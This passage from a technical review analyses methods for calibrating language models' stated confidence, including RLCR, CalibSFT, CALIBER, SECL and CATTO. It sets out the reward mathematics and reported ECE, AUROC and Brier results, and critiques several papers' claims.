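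However, a simple procedure can calibrate a model of any accuracy. For each letter the model can choose, the procedure records how often each of the four options is correct, then reports those frequencies in place of the model's probabilities. This makes both forms of ECE zero without lowering accuracy. Since the theory assumes that a model can represent any probability distribution, no model can lie above $a^*$. Models placed in the non-calibratable regime can therefore be calibrated, although this training did not achieve it.

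This procedure gives the same confidence to every answer with the same letter, so it could destroy nearly all discrimination. That loss would not show up in a theory based only on accuracy and ECE. In a related failure, a model that Xiao and colleagues trained with the miscalibration penalty alone ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

The second version's extra accuracy did not transfer either. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was within 1.4 points of the simpler method's for all four models.

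### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao provide better evidence that retraining can improve ranking. Their supervised run used 35,000 examples from the training sets of the seven benchmark tasks. The targets were the correct labels for classification tasks and the model's own correct solutions for GSM8K and TriviaQA. They used the model's own solutions because the original GSM8K solutions disrupted its way of reasoning. Training on the original solutions lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

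The model was also trained to judge its own answers. The training examples were a mix of its correct and incorrect solutions, each labeled with the appropriate "Yes" or "No".

Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, with gains on all seven tasks. Average accuracy also rose, from 78.2% to 82.0%, which makes some of the AUROC values hard to compare. On TriviaQA, however, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 with little change in accuracy.

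The published accuracy for each tenth of the TriviaQA answers allows a rough split of the improvement. Treating each tenth as one group with one score gives:

| TriviaQA | Calibration term | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.272 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

A good remapping of the original scores could have achieved the 0.105 reduction in calibration loss, about 70% of the total improvement. The rest came from a fall in refinement loss from 0.167 to 0.121, which required scores that better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

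It is less clear whether the training restored something that reinforcement learning had damaged. Xie, Liu and Yao describe it as restoring confidence, but they didn't test any version of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their training data came from the tested tasks and included labelled examples of the model's own errors, which one would also use to teach a model to detect errors for the first time. They report no results on other tasks, so it is unknown how far the improvement transfers.

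The DPO and GRPO runs used the same data without a comparable rise in AUROC, so the gain depended at least partly on the choice of loss.

### Why a Brier reward favours honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward good confidence directly. In *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues, the model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence $c$. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

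$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. If $p$ is 0.6, a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.20.

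The first term of the reward, $z$, removes the incentive to deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, which would earn the maximum reward if the penalty $-(c-z)^2$ were the only term. With both terms, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is correct, so answers more likely to be correct earn more.

The reward also favours discrimination. Averaged over many answers with overall accuracy $a$, honest confidence earns

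$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 0.6 after every answer because it cannot distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Its average reward is 0.36. If it can identify half of its answers as 90% likely to be right and the other half as 30% likely, its average reward rises to $(0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45$. The reward therefore favors better ranking, so if training with it fails to improve ranking, the cause must lie in the learning process rather than the objective.

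### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

The central finding of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) is that retraining can improve calibration while worsening discrimination. As Qwen3-8B trained on math questions with RLCR and two related methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

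The proposed explanation is that the model starts with a few high confidence values and rarely tries others. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own responses. If it almost never states a confidence of 0.30, it gets almost no feedback on whether 0.30 would have been better.

The paper proves this for a softmax over a fixed list of confidence values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient for the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

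$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ makes the gradient small for rare values, however good they are.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.30. The calibration part of the reward is $-0.21 - (c - 0.3)^2$ on average, which is $-0.6325$ for 0.95 and $-0.21$ for 0.30. The honest value is better by 0.4225. With two values, the gradient toward the honest one is the product of their probabilities times this difference:

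| Probability of stating 0.95 | Probability of stating 0.30 | Gradient toward 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The model that is almost always overconfident has the most to learn, but its gradient is only a thirteenth as large. Sampling makes the problem worse, because a group of responses that all state the same value offers no comparison between the two values. The experiments drew eight responses per question, and if each had a 0.02 probability of stating the other value, all eight would state 0.95 in 85% of cases.

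The proposition explains why learning is slow, but not why AUROC would fall. It also doesn't show that RLCR fails to improve the finished model. The same paper reports that RLCR raised average AUROC on eight held-out math benchmarks from 0.719 to 0.824, a large improvement in ranking.

The difference may come from the questions used. The training procedure discarded questions on which all eight responses were right or all were wrong. If the training curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest and hardest ones, which are the simplest to rank. The remaining set also changes as the model improves. The held-out values are a better guide to how the model will perform in use.

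### What CalibSFT changed

To widen the range of values before reinforcement learning begins, the paper adds a supervised stage called *CalibSFT*. The researchers first sampled 50 responses to each training question. If a share $q$ of them was correct, the target confidence for a response with correctness $z$ was

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

The confidence target depends on both how hard the question is for the model and whether the response is correct. On a question the model gets right 20% of the time, the target is 0.60 for a correct response and 0.10 for a wrong one. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, the targets are 0.95 and 0.45.

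Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected the same number of responses for each target value. They trained the model to state the target confidence after each of these responses, but to imitate the reasoning in only the correct ones.

On average, the targets match the model's accuracy on each question, but they don't account for what the model can detect about individual answers. If it can detect that an answer is certainly wrong, its confidence should be 0, but the target for the easier question above is 0.45. The later reinforcement learning can correct this.

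The table shows averages over eight math benchmarks and eight others, mostly trivia and reading comprehension. All the training data were math. RLVR, as before, rewards only correct answers:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
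| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On math, CalibSFT alone improved both the scale and the ranking. On the other benchmarks, it nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. A simple recalibration map fitted on those benchmarks could have improved the scale without harming the ranking.

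CalibSFT alone could also harm calibration. On GSM8K, where the model was right almost 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306 because the evenly spread targets made the model underconfident on easy questions. After RLCR, ECE was 0.028.

Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five methods tested, on both sets of benchmarks. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.11 on the math benchmarks and by 0.01 to 0.05 on the others. For RLCR, the gains were several times larger than the variation across three training runs.

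A wider range of confidence values does not by itself improve ranking. When the researchers skipped the step that balances the targets, the model used far fewer values after CalibSFT, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.817 compared with 0.799). They argue that the wider range helps the reinforcement learning that follows, but they measured these AUROCs before that stage.

Tie-breaking also doesn't explain the final gain. The researchers calculated a finer confidence score from the probabilities of the first digit after the decimal point. This score can separate answers even when their written confidence numbers tie, and with it, AUROC on math still rose from 0.836 for RLCR alone to 0.877 for CalibSFT followed by RLCR.

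Reinforcement learning on math lowered accuracy on LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic problems, from 52.9% to 31.8% with RLCR and to 29.3% with RLVR. Since RLVR has no calibration reward, that reward is probably not the cause of the drop. Accuracy was 42.3% when RLCR followed CalibSFT.

### Two confidences with two targets

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. The first number comes before any reasoning, so it can depend only on the question. Its target is the share of sampled responses to that question that are correct. The second number comes after the answer, and its target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward adds a Brier term for each number to the usual reward for correctness.

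The choice of target affects what the second number can represent. If the target were the success rate among eight responses to the question, the correctness of the answer itself would make up only one eighth of it, so training would do little to teach the model to lower its confidence after spotting an error. But the success rate is less noisy than the correctness of a single answer, which can make it easier to learn from.

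Finlay and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one. They trained on about 30,000 math problems and simplified several earlier methods so that all used the same procedure. The table shows results on 1,000 other problems of the same kind:

| Method | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
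| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After answering, success-rate target | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Before answering, success-rate target | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

After RLVR, the smaller model's ECE hardly changed, but its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all. RLCR substantially improved how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in both models, which supports the held-out results for Qwen3-8B.

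CALIBER had better ECE and AUROC than RLCR for the smaller model. For the larger model, its ECE was slightly better but its AUROC was slightly worse. The results are somewhat optimistic for all methods because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which checkpoint to report and to evaluate it.

The success-rate target worked better than expected for confidence stated after the answer, perhaps partly because AUROC mostly compares answers to different problems. With three responses to each of 1,000 problems, only about one in a thousand of the compared pairs involves two answers to the same problem. A score that reflects only how hard each problem is can therefore achieve a high AUROC.

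On new kinds of questions, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR depended on the size of the model. For the smaller model, CALIBER reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.161 to 0.082 but left AUROC almost the same (0.814 and 0.809), so a post-hoc map could have achieved the same improvement. For the larger model, AUROC also rose, from 0.808 to 0.857. CALIBER was also more accurate than RLCR on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger model answered 58.0% of them correctly with CALIBER, 42.8% with RLCR and 54.0% before calibration training.

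None of the methods solved calibration on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The smaller model answered about 5% of them correctly, and CALIBER gave it its best Brier score, 0.163. Stating a confidence of 5% after every answer would have given a better score of 0.048.

### Training while the model is in use

The methods described so far all require labelled answers. Hedna and colleagues avoid labels by training the model's stated confidence to match normalized P(True), which compares the model's answer with rival answers. Their method, SECL, runs while the model is answering questions. When the entropy of the model's output changes, which suggests a new type of question, SECL trains the model on a burst of 50 questions.

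For each question in the burst, the original model calculates normalized P(True). If this differs enough from the stated confidence, a small update moves the stated confidence part of the way toward P(True). For example, if the stated confidence is 0.90 and P(True) is 0.30, the training target is 0.825. The small steps limit the harm from errors in P(True). Training used only 6% to 26% of the 2,000 questions, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point.

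| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of normalized P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by more than half for every model, but AUROC rose for only one. Part of that rise may come from weakening the inverted ranking on TruthfulQA described earlier.

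Hedna and colleagues' claim that the trained model surpasses the signal it learned from holds for ECE but not for ranking answers, where normalized P(True) did better for all four models. Using normalized P(True) directly would be the better choice when ranking matters, although it takes about six passes per question, compared with an average of 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL.

When labels are available, a map fitted to them usually works better than SECL. Platt scaling of the original stated confidence had lower ECE, a lower Brier score and higher AUROC than SECL for every model except Llama 3.2-3B. SECL's results also depend on the order of the questions. When Hedna and colleagues reversed the order of the four datasets, ECE for Llama 3.1-8B rose from 0.083 to 0.189.

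### Changing the loss or the temperature during training

In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) try to keep preference tuning from damaging calibration, rather than repair the model afterward. They add a calibration penalty to the DPO loss, partly to save computation. They estimate that Xiao and colleagues' regularized fine-tuning takes 18 to 39 times as much computation as DPO.

The penalty is based on the average absolute difference between confidence $c$ and correctness. If a predicted token has a chance $q$ of being correct, this average is

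$$q(1-c) + (1-q)c = q + (1-2q)c$$

This expression is a straight line in $c$, so its minimum is at one of the ends. Parikh and colleagues say instead that the optimum is to match confidence to the chance of being correct, $q$. At $q = 0.6$, a confidence of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.48 and an ECE of zero, while a confidence of 1 gives a lower loss, 0.40, but an ECE of 0.40. RLCR uses squared error, which does not have this problem.

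In practice, they replace $q$ with an estimate based on the gap between the probabilities of the reference token and its most probable alternative. This does not solve the problem, because with two possible tokens the expected loss still favours full confidence whenever the top token is right more than half the time.

They nonetheless report that ECE was 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points lower than with DPO on familiar data and 1.5 to 10.4 points lower on new data, with a small average gain in accuracy. This is probably because the penalty lowers confidence where the model tends to be wrong, which counteracts DPO's sharpening. These figures don't show whether the ranking improved.

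A temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a model that needs no separate temperature for each domain. Their method has two nested levels. The lower level gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset, then fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy. The upper level adjusts those temperatures and offsets to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, making them less concentrated.

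Solving the lower level completely for every candidate setting would take far too much computation, so the algorithm approximates the solution with a few gradient steps. Jin and colleagues tested it on the same four models as Xiao and colleagues, and also on open-ended questions. They report the clearest advantages in domains outside the training data.

The upper level uses no labels, so it provides no direct information about which answers deserve lower confidence. On its own, it would be maximized by giving every token equal probability, and only the lower level prevents that. A perfectly flexible model would cancel any change in the temperatures by rescaling its logits, leaving the entropy unchanged. The method's effect must therefore come from the limits of the model or its training. The objective gives no specific reason to expect better ranking.

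### Refine, then calibrate

*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, proposes using training to minimize refinement loss and leaving calibration to a later step, an approach it calls "refine, then calibrate". Refinement loss and calibration loss can reach their minimums at different points in training. Stopping when their sum is lowest can therefore sacrifice some of the model's ability to discriminate in order to reduce a calibration error that a recalibration map could have corrected afterward.

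Suppose one checkpoint has a Brier score of 0.20, made up of 0.08 for calibration and 0.12 for refinement, and a later one has a score of 0.15, made up of 0.01 and 0.14. The later checkpoint has the better score before recalibration, but the earlier one has the better score afterward, at about 0.12 compared with 0.14. It is therefore better to fit a recalibration map to each checkpoint on validation data, keep the checkpoint with the lowest remaining loss, and correct its scale at the end.

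Finlay and colleagues chose checkpoints by a combined ranking on ECE and AUROC, which gives weight to calibration even though a post-hoc map can supply it later. Their 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before answering had an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.143. Its accuracy was 82.8%, so always stating 82.8% confidence would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.142. Another method, which trained confidence on a mix of the success rate and individual correctness, had a slightly higher ECE of 0.027, but its Brier score of 0.115 and AUROC of 0.811 make it the better starting point for recalibration.

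Software has to apply the final map, so if users see the number directly as the model writes it, training has to correct the scale too. This training doesn't remove the problem of new domains, since even CalibSFT followed by RLCR had an ECE of 0.182 outside math.

### Recovered or newly learned

A rise in AUROC after retraining could mean that the model recovered an ability that preference tuning had damaged, or that it learned a new one. None of the experiments described here distinguishes between these explanations for preference tuning. The design used by Xiao and colleagues comes closest because it follows one model from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to repair, but they plot only ECE.

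ReDoubt, a reinforcement learning method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trains confidence in a model that has already gone through RLVR. Most of the resulting gain in AUROC went beyond recovering what RLVR had removed. On math, AUROC was 0.719 before RLVR, 0.732 after it and 0.811 after ReDoubt, so there was no loss from RLVR to recover. On the other benchmarks the values were 0.657, 0.642 and 0.699, so at most 0.015 of the 0.057 gain could be recovery. But Qwen3-8B had been through extensive training before RLVR, and these numbers do not show what that earlier training had removed.

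A direct test would apply the same repair training to versions of a model from before and after preference tuning, then have both score the same fixed answers on tasks absent from the repair data. Suppose AUROC is 0.80 before tuning and 0.75 after, and repair training brings both models to 0.85. The untuned model's gain of 0.05 must be new learning, so about half of the tuned model's gain of 0.10 is recovery. If repair instead brought the untuned model to 0.85 but the tuned one only to 0.80, tuning would have done damage that this training could not undo.
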